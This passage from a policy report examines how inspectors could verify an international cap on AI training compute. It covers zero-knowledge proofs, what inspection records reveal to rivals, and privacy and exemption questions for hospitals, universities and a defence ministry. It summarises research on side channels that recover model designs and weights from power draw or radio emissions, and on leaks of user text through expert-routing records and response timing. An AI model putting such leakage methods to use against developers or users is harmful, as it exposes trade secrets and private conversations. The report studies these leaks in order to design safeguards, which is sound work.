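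| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One test of a finished model | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | One test of a finished model | 131 seconds |

VeriLoRA's figure is less encouraging for this purpose than it looks, because this kind of fine-tuning adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The zkLLMPoT figures are for testing a finished model rather than training one. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. This could help enforce a rule about what a model can do, but it does not show how much computation produced the model. The times are also totals of separate benchmarks that Liang and colleagues ran for each main operation.

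The developer's legal run trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which would take a million steps at 15 million tokens a step. Generating a million proofs at VeriLoRA's speed would take one chip about eight years, so a few hundred chips could manage it. The main obstacle is the size of each step, which processes 15 million tokens and changes all 100 billion weights.

FlashProve's speed roughly indicates how fast the best current methods might be if someone extended them to training. *Sable* (2026), a paper on another proof system, reports that FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active weight and token, compared with 30.2 trillionths for zkLLM on an older chip. At FlashProve's rate, proving only the forward passes of the developer's run would take 37 times as much chip time as the run itself. If proving the backward pass takes twice as long as proving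 the forward passes, the total is about 110 times the run's chip time, or 16 years on the same 5,000 chips. This is optimistic, since it leaves out the weight updates and nobody has proved training at that speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times, which would mean some 71,000 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only random samples of a training run. Before the run, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During the run, the chips fingerprint selected intermediate results at every step, and a separate device fingerprints the traffic between servers. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that the results match both sets of fingerprints. The proof checks the chips' actual rounded arithmetic, so the run must be exactly repeatable.

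They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly to make the run repeatable and not counting the cost of producing the proofs. They expect a working demonstration about three years after their June 2026 paper, but they list 13 open problems and have not yet measured the whole system. The first version also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and models such as Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token, which would rule out much of the most advanced work in 2026.

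### The rest of the chips' time

Even a perfect proof that took little computation would show only that a declared computation gave the declared result, not what else the chips did. Song writes that a FlashProve-Next proof is "not about which GPU executed what", because it shows only that the provider has a valid record of the calculation.

This limits what FlashProve could do for an agreement on training. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), suggests that such proofs could contribute to "a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements." Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who wants to confirm that a company is using its chips for inference and not for secret training, but the proofs alone cannot confirm this.

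Suppose the chatbot service proves all of its billion answers a day. Those answers account for about 2 × 10²³ operations, but its 6,000 chips could do up to 5.2 × 10²³ a day at full speed. The unaccounted-for capacity would add up to 10²⁵ operations in about 31 days. The service may be honest, since chips rarely run at full speed, but the proofs do not show how long the answers took to produce. Rerunning them on the same type of chip would give some idea of the time needed.

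The inspector therefore has to combine the proofs with an account of all the site's chip time. Proofs of declared work can supply part of that account, but something outside the proof has to connect the work to particular chips and hours. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the device on the network provides some of this connection. They include it because the inspected party supplies every other fingerprint. The device does not detect traffic that stays inside a server.

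Zero-knowledge proofs could also keep the account itself private. Suppose trusted recorders at the invented site sign an entry for each job, listing its chip-hours, an upper limit on its operations, and the fingerprints that link it to other jobs. The operator could prove that the entries cover 99 percent of the site's chip-hours, and that no set of linked jobs exceeds the cap, without showing any entry. The inspector would learn nothing about the hospital's 60 chips or the ministry's busy periods.

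Such a proof would mostly involve adding up a few thousand numbers, so it should take far less computation than proving a model's arithmetic. It would be only as reliable as the recorders. For most tenants, though, it would be a more useful application of zero-knowledge proofs than FlashProve, because it hides the metadata that other methods expose.

### What the claim gives away

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the claim being proved, so what an inspector learns depends on how the claim is worded. A proof that "this run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations" hides the model, the data and the exact total, but it reveals that a run took place, and its date suggests when the run ended. If the developer had to register a cryptographic commitment for every new set of weights, the register would show how often it produced a new model, including models it had not announced.

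Some proofs disclose more than others. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its design. The method of Liang and colleagues also requires the auditor to know the design, and it reveals the model's test score, which a competitor would want.

An agreement could avoid much of this by requiring every large site to send the same statement each month: "No training run that used chips here has exceeded the cap." Sites with no training would send it too, so the statement would not reveal whether a run had taken place. The ministry could send it without disclosing anything about its own work. A competitor might still draw conclusions from a long series of results, especially if the cap changed.

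The proof's size, timing and failures must not depend on the secrets behind it, or the monthly statement could reveal something about them. Song sets the same condition for FlashProve-Next. According to Infobae, Anthropic has left this problem open in FlashProve, where the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Sending every proof on a fixed date would hide small differences in timing. The agreement would also need a grace period for broken equipment, so that a late proof would not immediately raise questions about the tenants' work.

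## What training-run metadata tells competitors

A monthly statement that no run exceeded the cap would tell a competitor very little. But most of the methods described so far would also give the inspector dates, chip counts, totals and the links between jobs. An inspector from a rival state could pass these facts to that state's AI companies, and a spy could steal them from an international agency.

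### Reading the inspector's records

| What the inspector holds | What a rival could infer about the AI developer |
|---|---|
| Start date and chip count | When the run must end, and roughly when the model will come out |
| Total operations | The approximate size of the model |
| Total operations and chip-hours | How efficiently its engineers use the chips |
| Interruptions | How reliable its machines are, and whether training went wrong |
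| Network layout | How it divides the model among chips |
| Number of smaller runs | How fast it experiments, and whether a large run is coming |
| Chips outside the run | How much faster it could go in a hurry |

A rival can use the cap to calculate the date by which a training run must end. The developer's legal run uses 5,000 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed, or 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate it would reach the cap of 10²⁵ operations after 58 days, so a run that starts on March 1 has to stop by April 28. If the developer usually releases a model three months after training ends, the rival can expect a release by late July and schedule its own launch for mid-July.

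The developer rents 14,000 chips in all. A rival who knows this can calculate that the developer could finish the same run in 19 days instead of 52 by moving every chip from its public service and experiments to the run.

Interruptions are harder to interpret, since a broken switch may be all that stopped a job. But the fingerprints that link jobs into runs would also show which checkpoint each job started from. If a job starts from a checkpoint several days old, training probably went wrong and the developer discarded those days of work.

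Network records reveal know-how that customers hide even from their cloud provider. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a fault-finding tool for a cloud platform whose customers do not disclose how they set up their training. The tool uses records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much, but not what the data contained. From one minute of these records, it identified every training job in the tests and how each one divided its model among chips. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3 percent. An inspector who kept such records for the links between chips could learn the same things. A device that only fingerprints traffic at the edge of the site would reveal much less.

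Developers test a method in small runs before they commit to it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who calls such experiments essential before a long and costly run. A burst of small runs followed by a week of little activity could therefore mean that the developer has settled on a method. The type of work can also reveal a change of method. If the large runs shrink while more chips generate text that no customer requested, the developer may be shifting to reinforcement learning.

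States would draw similar conclusions about each other. An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on strategy, warns that monitoring could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Patterns of outages could show how reliable its computing is. The article considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large runs in advance to reduce the risk of surprise. The two sides would then want to exchange start dates. An agreement that sets a cap can try to keep start dates out of the inspector's records, since they are only a by-product of checking the cap.

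### Estimating a model's size

The total number of operations gives a rival a good start on the size of the model. The rule from the first section was

C = 6ND

where C is the number of training operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. One equation cannot fix both N and D, so the rival needs another. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of computation by using about 20 tokens per weight, or D = 20N. Putting this into the rule gives

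C = 120N², so N = √(C/120)

Suppose the records show a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would be legal only under a much higher cap than the one in the earlier examples. Dividing by 120 gives about 4.2 × 10²⁴, whose square root is about 2 × 10¹². The rival concludes that the model has about 2 trillion weights and that the developer trained it on about 41 trillion tokens.

Such estimates can be quite close. Jiang and colleagues mention that Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, for which the formula gives 505 billion weights. That is 25 percent too high but would be useful to a competitor who knew nothing else.

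The formula is less accurate for the invented developer. A rival would infer 274 billion weights from its 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the model has 100 billion. The developer used 150 tokens per weight, and the formula assumes 20. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it costs less to run for each user.

Two common practices, sparsity and reinforcement learning, also make the estimate less reliable. Sparse models use only some of their weights for each token. N in the formula counts only those weights, so the formula would miss 96 percent of the weights in Llama 4 Maverick. Reinforcement learning adds operations that the formula does not account for, because the model generates its attempts through inference. The next table shows how much the rival's estimate changes with its assumptions for the same 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

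| What the rival assumes | Weights in use per token | Tokens in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per weight | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 20 tokens per weight, with half of all operations spent on reinforcement learning | 1.4 trillion | 29 trillion |
| 150 tokens per weight | 0.75 trillion | 112 trillion |

Learning the number of training tokens can remove most of this doubt. If the developer mentions in an interview that it used 60 trillion tokens, the rival no longer needs the rule from 2022. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 6 × 60 trillion gives 1.4 trillion weights in use per token, as long as reinforcement learning took only a small share of the computation. The size of a saved checkpoint gives the total number of weights, at about two bytes each for the weights alone. For a sparse model, comparing that total with the number in use per token shows how sparse it is.

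A power meter could supply the missing fact as well. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm of a training run varies with the model's size, the number of tokens in each step and the way the developer divides the work. If the meter shows that a step takes 4.5 seconds, the developer's 5,000 chips do 9 × 10¹⁸ operations per step. A rival who also knows that each step uses 15 million tokens can divide that total by 6 × 15 million to get the correct figure of 100 billion weights.

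Knowing a model's size helps a rival estimate what it will cost to run, but helps less in predicting how good it will be. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Competitors can already find public estimates of some training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, used public sources to estimate that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It based these estimates on known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up its training. Epoch AI puts the total computation at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the example above.

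Dividing that total by the chip-hours gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or 56 percent of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Both the total and the chip-hours depend on assumptions, so the result is weak evidence of how efficiently xAI's engineers use their chips. The same calculation with an inspector's records would show their actual efficiency. A competitor whose own chips reach only 30 percent would learn that it has room to improve.

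Outsiders also have a fair idea of how much computing power the largest AI companies use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta's superintelligence group, including their rented capacity. It estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. An inspector's chip count would mainly refine the existing estimates for these companies, but it might provide the first available figure for a start-up that nobody tracks.

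A company's total spending on computing can reveal more when combined with public information about its models. In a case from January 2026, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development while preparing to sell shares to the public. Most of their models were public, so Epoch AI could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with that spending. The final runs accounted for a minority of the spending at both companies, as they did at OpenAI. The rest presumably includes many experiments and unreleased models.

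Outsiders usually estimate a training run after the model is public, and they rarely hear about runs that failed. An inspector's records could cover both failed runs and experiments while the developer was still deciding what to build.

### Physical traces of a model's design

Sensors could also reveal a model's design, including its number of layers (the stages through which data passes) and the size and type of each one. Companies treat many of these settings, called hyperparameters, as trade secrets. Several studies have recovered them from side channels (physical traces of computation such as power draw, heat and radio emissions).

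In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) measured the power draw and temperature of an Nvidia A40 data center chip while it ran small public models. From these measurements, their software correctly identified the family of a language model 89 percent of the time on average, and that of an image model 85 percent. Running other programs on the same chip hardly reduced its accuracy for language models. The software also classified the public models' hyperparameters with 100 percent accuracy, but it only had to choose from a short list. The list had two entries for Meta's language models and four for Google's T5 family, and no such list would include a developer's unreleased design.

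Nvidia replied that operators should turn off telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) repeats this advice and cites another study, in which one tenant of a shared chip identified the language model another tenant was running.

Radio emissions carry similar information over a distance. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, tested five consumer graphics cards from up to six meters away, in some cases through a wall. They inferred the sequence of layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and the hyperparameters with 94 percent. Their system could also handle new designs made up of the kinds of layers it had been trained on. Its accuracy on layers fell to an average of 70.5 percent when it was trained on one generation of chip and tested on another.

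The weights are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected traces of a language model's weights in a graphics card's emissions from one meter away, through glass. To narrow down just one of the model's roughly one billion weights, they made 2 million recordings and assumed they already knew seven of its neighbors. They call using these distant traces "not yet practical" and say that metal shielding would block the emissions.

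All of these experiments studied finished models on a single chip, and most of the models were small. The developer is training a model with 100 billion weights on 5,000 chips at once. Xiao and colleagues leave models that occupy several chips to future work. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists changing input sizes, mixed number formats and scheduling among the sources of noise in such traces. Someone outside the building would probably learn little about the model's design.

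An inspector's sensor is in a better position, because it can sit on the power cable of one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a slower sensor would still detect training, but it may not protect the design, since Chaudhuri and colleagues needed only about seven readings a second. It would be safer for the sensor itself to classify the work as training or inference, send out only that label and erase the recording, but the inspector could not then reanalyze the recording with a better classifier.

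### What the remedies cost in detection

The simplest way for an agreement to limit the metadata that reaches the inspector is to report only whether a run is above or below the cap. This hides the run's size almost completely, but someone still has to add up the linked jobs first, or a run split among several sites would pass. The inspector also gets no warning that a run is approaching the cap.

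Even a band as broad as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations narrows down a model's size. Estimated size grows with the square root of the operations, so under the rule from 2022 this tenfold band implies between 0.9 and 2.9 trillion weights. Bands also make totals uncertain. If two linked jobs each fall between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, their total could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵, so the inspector could not tell whether together they had exceeded a cap of 10²⁵.

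The more developers a band includes, the better it protects each of them. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. With only 30 models, most of them probably from a few well-known companies, a rival could often guess which company a run belonged to.

Delaying the records helps protect the developer from competitors, because a start date loses most of its value once the model is public. But a 90-day delay is dangerous, because in that time the developer's 14,000 chips, running at peak speed, could do nearly eleven times as many operations as the cap allows. Even if the operator hands over fingerprints immediately, the inspector won't learn of a violation until the records arrive 90 days later. A better arrangement would delay the details of legal runs but alert the inspector as soon as a run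 passed the cap.

Pooling means reporting one figure for several sites, but the cap applies to each run, and a pooled total reveals little about any one run. Twelve legal runs of 9 × 10²⁴ operations add up to more than ten times the cap, while a pool with half that total could include a run at twice the cap. Members of a pool can also subtract their own share, so in a pool of two, each learns the other's exact figure. Pooling the answers about compliance works better, so that the inspector learns only that no site in the group broke the rule. If one did, the inspector would have to question all of them.

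Adding a random error to the total also hides the exact figure, but it may make a developer that obeyed the cap appear to have exceeded it. Suppose a device adds a bell-shaped error, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the cap, to a developer's total of 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported figure would be above the cap about 16 percent of the time. A run 10 percent over the cap would be reported as under it equally often. To reduce false alarms to one in a thousand, the developer would have to stop at 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations and give up almost a third of its allowance. The device must also use the same error each time it reports the same run, because otherwise a rival could average 25 reports and cut the uncertainty to a fifth.

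Matching records inside an information barrier sacrifices the least ability to detect violations. The barrier is a device that examines sensitive records and shows only an agreed result. Scher and Thiergart expect operators to keep a registry of the workloads on their chips, which would be the file competitors most wanted to see. The barrier could read the exact entries, link the jobs, add up the operations and report only whether any run had passed the cap. It needs no bands or random errors, and it can report immediately. However, the inspector could not notice anything the barrier's designers had not thought to look for, such as an odd gap in the records. Both sides would also have to trust the device, which brings back the problems of keys and hardware. The War on the Rocks article expresses doubt that anyone has yet shown that this way of separating evidence from secrets works against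 a determined state.

### How yes-or-no answers reveal a schedule

Even a perfect barrier can reveal too much if it reports the answer to a badly chosen question often enough. Suppose it reports every week whether a site did any training large enough to need registration. Neither answer indicates a violation, and a single answer is nearly useless to a rival. But over two years, the 104 answers might show four blocks of seven or eight weeks with a "yes", separated by gaps. If the developer released a model about twelve weeks after each of the first three blocks, the rival can estimate when the fourth model will be released. The rival can also see whether the gaps are getting shorter, which would mean that the developer is speeding up.

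Monthly answers would make these dates less precise, but the inspector could learn of a problem up to a month late. Asking only whether any run has exceeded the cap, as in the monthly statement described earlier, works better because an honest site's answer never changes. This holds only while the cap stays well above the size of the developer's runs. If governments lowered the cap from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ and the developer asked for permission to finish a run, the request would reveal that the run's planned total was between those two numbers.

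Failures can also reveal the training schedule. Suppose the device returns "inconclusive" on 2 percent of ordinary days but on 10 percent of days with a large training run, perhaps because it has more records to process. Five inconclusive days out of 50 would be about 68 times as likely during a large run as without one. The designers could prevent this by making the device fail equally often whatever the chips are doing, but they would have to test it under heavy training to confirm that it does.

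A rival can also combine the answers with other evidence. The War on the Rocks article mentions electricity use, satellite images, hiring and publications, and points out that a government has to consider what later AI systems might infer from stored answers. An agreement could require inspectors to delete answers after a fixed period, but it would be hard to prove that a rival state had not kept a copy.

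## Users' conversations, research and government work

People who use a chatbot may have asked it about an illness, a lawsuit or a colleague. They cannot weigh the loss of their privacy against the benefits of an agreement, as the AI developer can with its trade secrets. Under a rule that stops training but allows inference, inspectors have to confirm that the chips said to be answering users' questions really are, and the users' conversations are evidence of this.

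### How much of a chatbot's traffic inspectors need

Some of the evidence could come from the slow wiring that Scher and Thiergart propose, which can carry text but not the data exchanged in large-scale training. In their example, based on a Meta model with 405 billion weights, a group of 128 chips receives about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Ordinary training would send 131 gigabytes a second each way, about 1.5 million times as much. Even if better methods cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, it would still be about 150 times the text traffic.

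One proposal would limit data transfer to 125 kilobytes a second. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a fast connection about every two days. Inspectors would never handle users' conversations, but confirming a full pause would require more evidence than the wiring can provide.

Rerunning a random sample of answers in a sealed facility would supply some of it. The invented chatbot gives about 30 billion answers a month. If inspectors check 300 of them, someone who asks ten questions a day has about a one in 330,000 chance each month of having an answer opened. Storage exposes users far more, because the operator has to keep every conversation that inspectors might still pick.

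| Type of check | Answers in storage | Answers that inspection machines open each month |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement only | None | None |
| Sampling, with only the sample kept | 300 a month | 300 |
| Sampling, with everything kept for three days | 3 billion | 300 |
| Recording, with everything kept for a year | 365 billion | 300, plus any that inspectors ask for later |
| A filter that reads everything | Only those it flags | 30 billion |

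Baker and colleagues point out that prompts can include medical data or classified intelligence, and that OpenAI and Anthropic offer options under which they keep no data. A duty to store conversations would conflict with those options. Large customers could instead keep their own records and submit them when asked, and small customers could vouch for their data. A law firm, for example, might confirm that it sent the chatbot 4,000 requests this month. A large violation would then require an implausible number of customers to lie. But the firm might not notice if a smaller model than the declared one had answered, so the operator could declare more computation than it performed.

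The filter in the last row is for agreements that ban certain uses of AI, and a pause on training does not need it. Scher and Thiergart describe a program that reads every prompt and answer and reports only "permitted" or "not permitted". A committee from several countries could examine what it flags, using computers with no outside connection. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand of a billion daily answers, the committee would receive a million innocent conversations a day. Scher and Thiergart think the program could miss many violations and still be useful, because serious misuse takes many requests and inspectors need to catch only one. Its designers could therefore make it flag very little. With one false alarm per 100 million answers, the committee would receive ten a day. Scher and Thiergart concede that examining even those without leaking secrets may be difficult.

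### Duties to patients, clients and users

Existing law would restrict an operator that stored or opened this material for an inspector. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data for a customer must follow the customer's instructions unless European or national law requires otherwise. The regulation also limits how long anyone may keep the data and gives health data extra protection. A machine that rereads a scan in a sealed facility is processing personal data even if no person sees it. A foreign authority's demand does not normally justify handing data over unless it rests on an international agreement. An inspection treaty could meet that condition, though a court might still find that the inspectors collected more than they needed.

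HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a contract with any cloud company that stores identifiable patient records for them, even in encrypted form. The contract restricts what the company may do with the records. HIPAA allows disclosures that another law requires, so Congress could allow for inspections by passing a law that requires operators to cooperate. Without such a law, an operator that cooperated voluntarily might be in breach.

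Lawyers also worry about legal privilege, which keeps confidential advice from courts and opponents. A client who willingly shares the advice with an outsider can lose that protection, so a law firm would want the agreement to say that a compulsory inspection does not count as sharing. Governments would have to settle such points in domestic law before the first inspection, because the operator cannot waive rights that belong to patients and clients.

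### Metadata that gives away the text

Negotiators might try to avoid these problems by limiting inspectors to metadata, but some metadata is detailed enough to reveal what people wrote. Many large models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parts called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts at every layer.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested whether someone who saw only which experts a model chose could work out the text. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts at each layer. Their software recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens in 32-token passages.

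This is less surprising given how much information the choices of experts can carry. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 experts out of 32, so one choice can carry up to log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15 bits, and 24 choices up to 363 bits. From the choices the model made, Nuriyev and Kulp estimated a tighter limit of 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Much of the 206 bits repeats between layers or depends on earlier words, but that still leaves ample capacity to identify the token.

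The experiment covered one model and short passages. Nuriyev and Kulp also assumed that the observer already had the router's choices from all 24 layers, so the experiment does not show that anyone can read conversations from a power meter. Random errors in the choices made the software less accurate but did not stop the leak. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should protect routing records as carefully as the text.

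A meter on the site's main power supply is probably far too coarse to show routing. A recorder on the links between chips is more worrying, because operators often place a model's experts on different chips, so the traffic reflects the router's choices. An agreement that let inspectors keep "traffic metadata" from those links might in effect let them keep users' conversations.

Encrypted traffic between a chatbot and its users shows less, but it can still reveal the topic. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) reported that this information was enough to tell medical from programming questions on the ChatGPT website about 80 percent of the time.

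In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models with 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could pick out a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

The projection is uncertain because, even if the software made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 13 conversations for each one it correctly identified. The finding that topics leak is more certain, although the leak was much weaker for some models.

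OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random filler to their answers. McDonald and Bar Or found that this reduces the leak but does not remove it. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. An inspector's recorder that fingerprinted about 100 packets together would probably obscure the pattern too.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that poorly designed monitoring could threaten personal privacy and commercial secrets. An agreement could guard against this by defining metadata in terms of its level of detail, such as how often a device may take a reading and how many packets it must combine. Researchers could then try to recover text from sample records before anyone installed the device.

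### Simulations and small research budgets

The university's protein simulations are neither training nor inference, but they run on chips that could do both. A power sensor like the one that Gargiulo and Kulp tested could help to tell them apart from AI work. Baker and colleagues list several other ways to deal with such programs:

- The university could move the simulation to ordinary processors, which the agreement would not cover. Many simulations would run much more slowly there.
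- The university could replace the simulation with a neural network, which inspectors could check like other AI work. That would change the science to suit the inspection, and somebody would first have to train the network.
- The inspector and the university could develop a check for this type of simulation, perhaps by rerunning parts of it.
- The inspector could classify the work from its code, the way data moves between chips, or the layout of the cluster.
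- If the work is not sensitive, the university could simply show it to the inspector.

Openness is probably the easiest choice for methods the university has already published. For unpublished work, the university would want a check that kept the code secret. Some projects will not fit the category, because a research group may simulate proteins and then train a model on the results. A full pause would forbid the training unless it exempted small runs.

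Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers separate from other computing, partly because non-AI work that uses a lot of power can make a site's power readings useless. Separation would spare ordinary computers from inspection, but it would not help the university much, because inspectors would have to account for its AI chips wherever they were.

Compliance also costs a small customer more per chip. Suppose declaring programs, keeping records and answering questions takes $200,000 of staff time a year. That would add about 10 cents per chip-hour for the university, which rents 900 chips from March to May, about 38 cents for the hospital, and less than a fifth of a cent for the AI developer. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or cheap shared computing to bring small owners' chips into large data centers. An operator could then spread the cost of monitoring equipment over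 many customers and might handle some of the paperwork.

An exemption for small research customers would be simpler, but it could weaken the cap. If it covered customers with up to 900 chips, ten of them working together could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 13 days at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. With a limit of 60 chips, the same run would take 150 customers, and that many institutions would find it hard to keep the run secret. The limit should depend on size rather than on the word "research", because any company could put that word in a subsidiary's name.

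### Military and intelligence work

For the ministry, the easiest outcome would be an exemption. But its 3,000 chips could do about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at peak speed, more than nine times the cap. The largest number of chips that could run unchecked for a year without reaching the cap is

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 317

That figure would have to cover all the country's exempt agencies combined. It would halve if the chips used the faster 8-bit format. A run could still continue into the following year.

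Another remedy is to use separate sites. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors there might see secrets unrelated to AI. They think governments could follow this advice within one to two years. At the invented site, the ministry would move its chips to a separate building, away from any base, and the hospital would no longer share a building with a target for foreign spies. However, the new building's size and electricity use would show roughly how much computing the ministry has, which is harder to see while its 3,000 chips sit among 20,000. The move by itself also proves nothing, because the ministry is effectively exempt from inspection if inspectors cannot enter the new building.

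Sealed devices would let the ministry stay where it is. They could match the chips' activity against earlier recordings, as in Kimpson's experiment. For secret work, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors examine the program and make these recordings while it runs on harmless text, before the ministry loads its documents. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sports to produce much the same readings as when it answers questions about cybersecurity. This is plausible for coarse readings, but Nuriyev and Kulp's results suggest that very detailed ones could differ with the text. The sensor therefore has to be precise enough to identify the program but too coarse to reveal the documents, and nobody has yet shown what level of precision meets both requirements.

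The agreement could let the ministry respond to an alarm by repeating the job on harmless text before it had to reveal any documents. Inspectors who saw the code would also be a risk, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that these inspectors might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home.

Since the ministry only translates and sorts text, slow wiring may suit it better than sensors. Its chips would fit into 24 groups of up to 128. An agency that analyzes satellite video would need a different check.

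| Option for the ministry | What inspectors learn | What it costs the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Little or nothing | Room for nine forbidden runs a year |
| National quota of 317 exempt chips | The number of exempt chips | A forbidden run becomes possible after a year |
| Separate site with inspections | Location, chip count and power use | Little, if inspectors can also check the work |
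| Slow wiring | Chip count and layout | Little, as long as large training runs need fast connections |
| Sealed sensors | When the chips are busy, and whether the work matches | Depends on accuracy that nobody has tested on such work |

### Who gains from a government exemption

If governments were exempt and companies were not, only governments and any contractors whose runs counted as government work could legally build the most advanced AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state project to build superintelligence would give those who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. Such a project would also have to move quickly and in secret, without public input. The paper is about a race between states, but an exemption would create similar conditions and also remove private competitors.

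If the cap did not bind governments, whichever rival state had more government chips would benefit most. The other would have good reason to distrust the agreement, since Katzke and Futerman expect states to treat a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival. Hospitals and universities would bear the burden of inspection under a cap that exempted their own government.

A government can fairly reply that much of its computing, like the ministry's translation, is harmless. That is a reason to find a check the ministry can tolerate. If negotiators still need an exemption to get an agreement, exempting a fixed number of chips would be safer than exempting "national security" work, because inspectors can count the chips that aren't exempt, while each government would decide for itself what "national security" covers.

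## How weapons and chemical inspections protect secrets

The ministry at the invented site wants an exemption because it fears what foreign inspectors would learn. Governments resisted weapons inspections for the same reason long before AI chips existed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to tell whether a state is arming in secret, but not so much that a rival could use the knowledge to win an arms race or a war.

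Their model of two states sets a lower and an upper limit on access. If one leaves out a small discount for the future, a state gains nothing by cheating as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here τ (tau) is the chance that monitoring detects secret arming in a given period, and λ (lambda) is the chance that the arming succeeds in that period. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. A side that cheats loses the reward if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, since success soon becomes known. With λ = 0.2, G = 30, k = 1 and S = 10, inspectors need a 37.5 percent chance of detecting an attempt to deter cheating. If G is 50 instead, they need an 87.5 percent chance, so a technology that could quickly decide a war requires close monitoring.

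Access has an upper limit because the more the monitoring state sees, the more it learns about its rival's weaknesses. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to attack or outbuild the rival than to keep the agreement. The rival expects this and refuses that much access. A deal is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no more than the most the rival can safely allow. In the model, two states could always reach a deal, even with imperfect inspections, if the inspections revealed nothing except compliance.

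The secret a government wants to protect may be a weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe it has could object to a chip count for the same reason.

Better instruments can ease the trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own. According to Coe and Vaynman, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead gave inspectors much narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but hid the details of permitted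 ones. American officials accepted this system knowing that it could miss some violations.

### Where rented chips stand

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 technologies on two scales in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and inspectors need to see more when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are likely to come across more unrelated secrets.

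| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that relied on spying or limited inspections |
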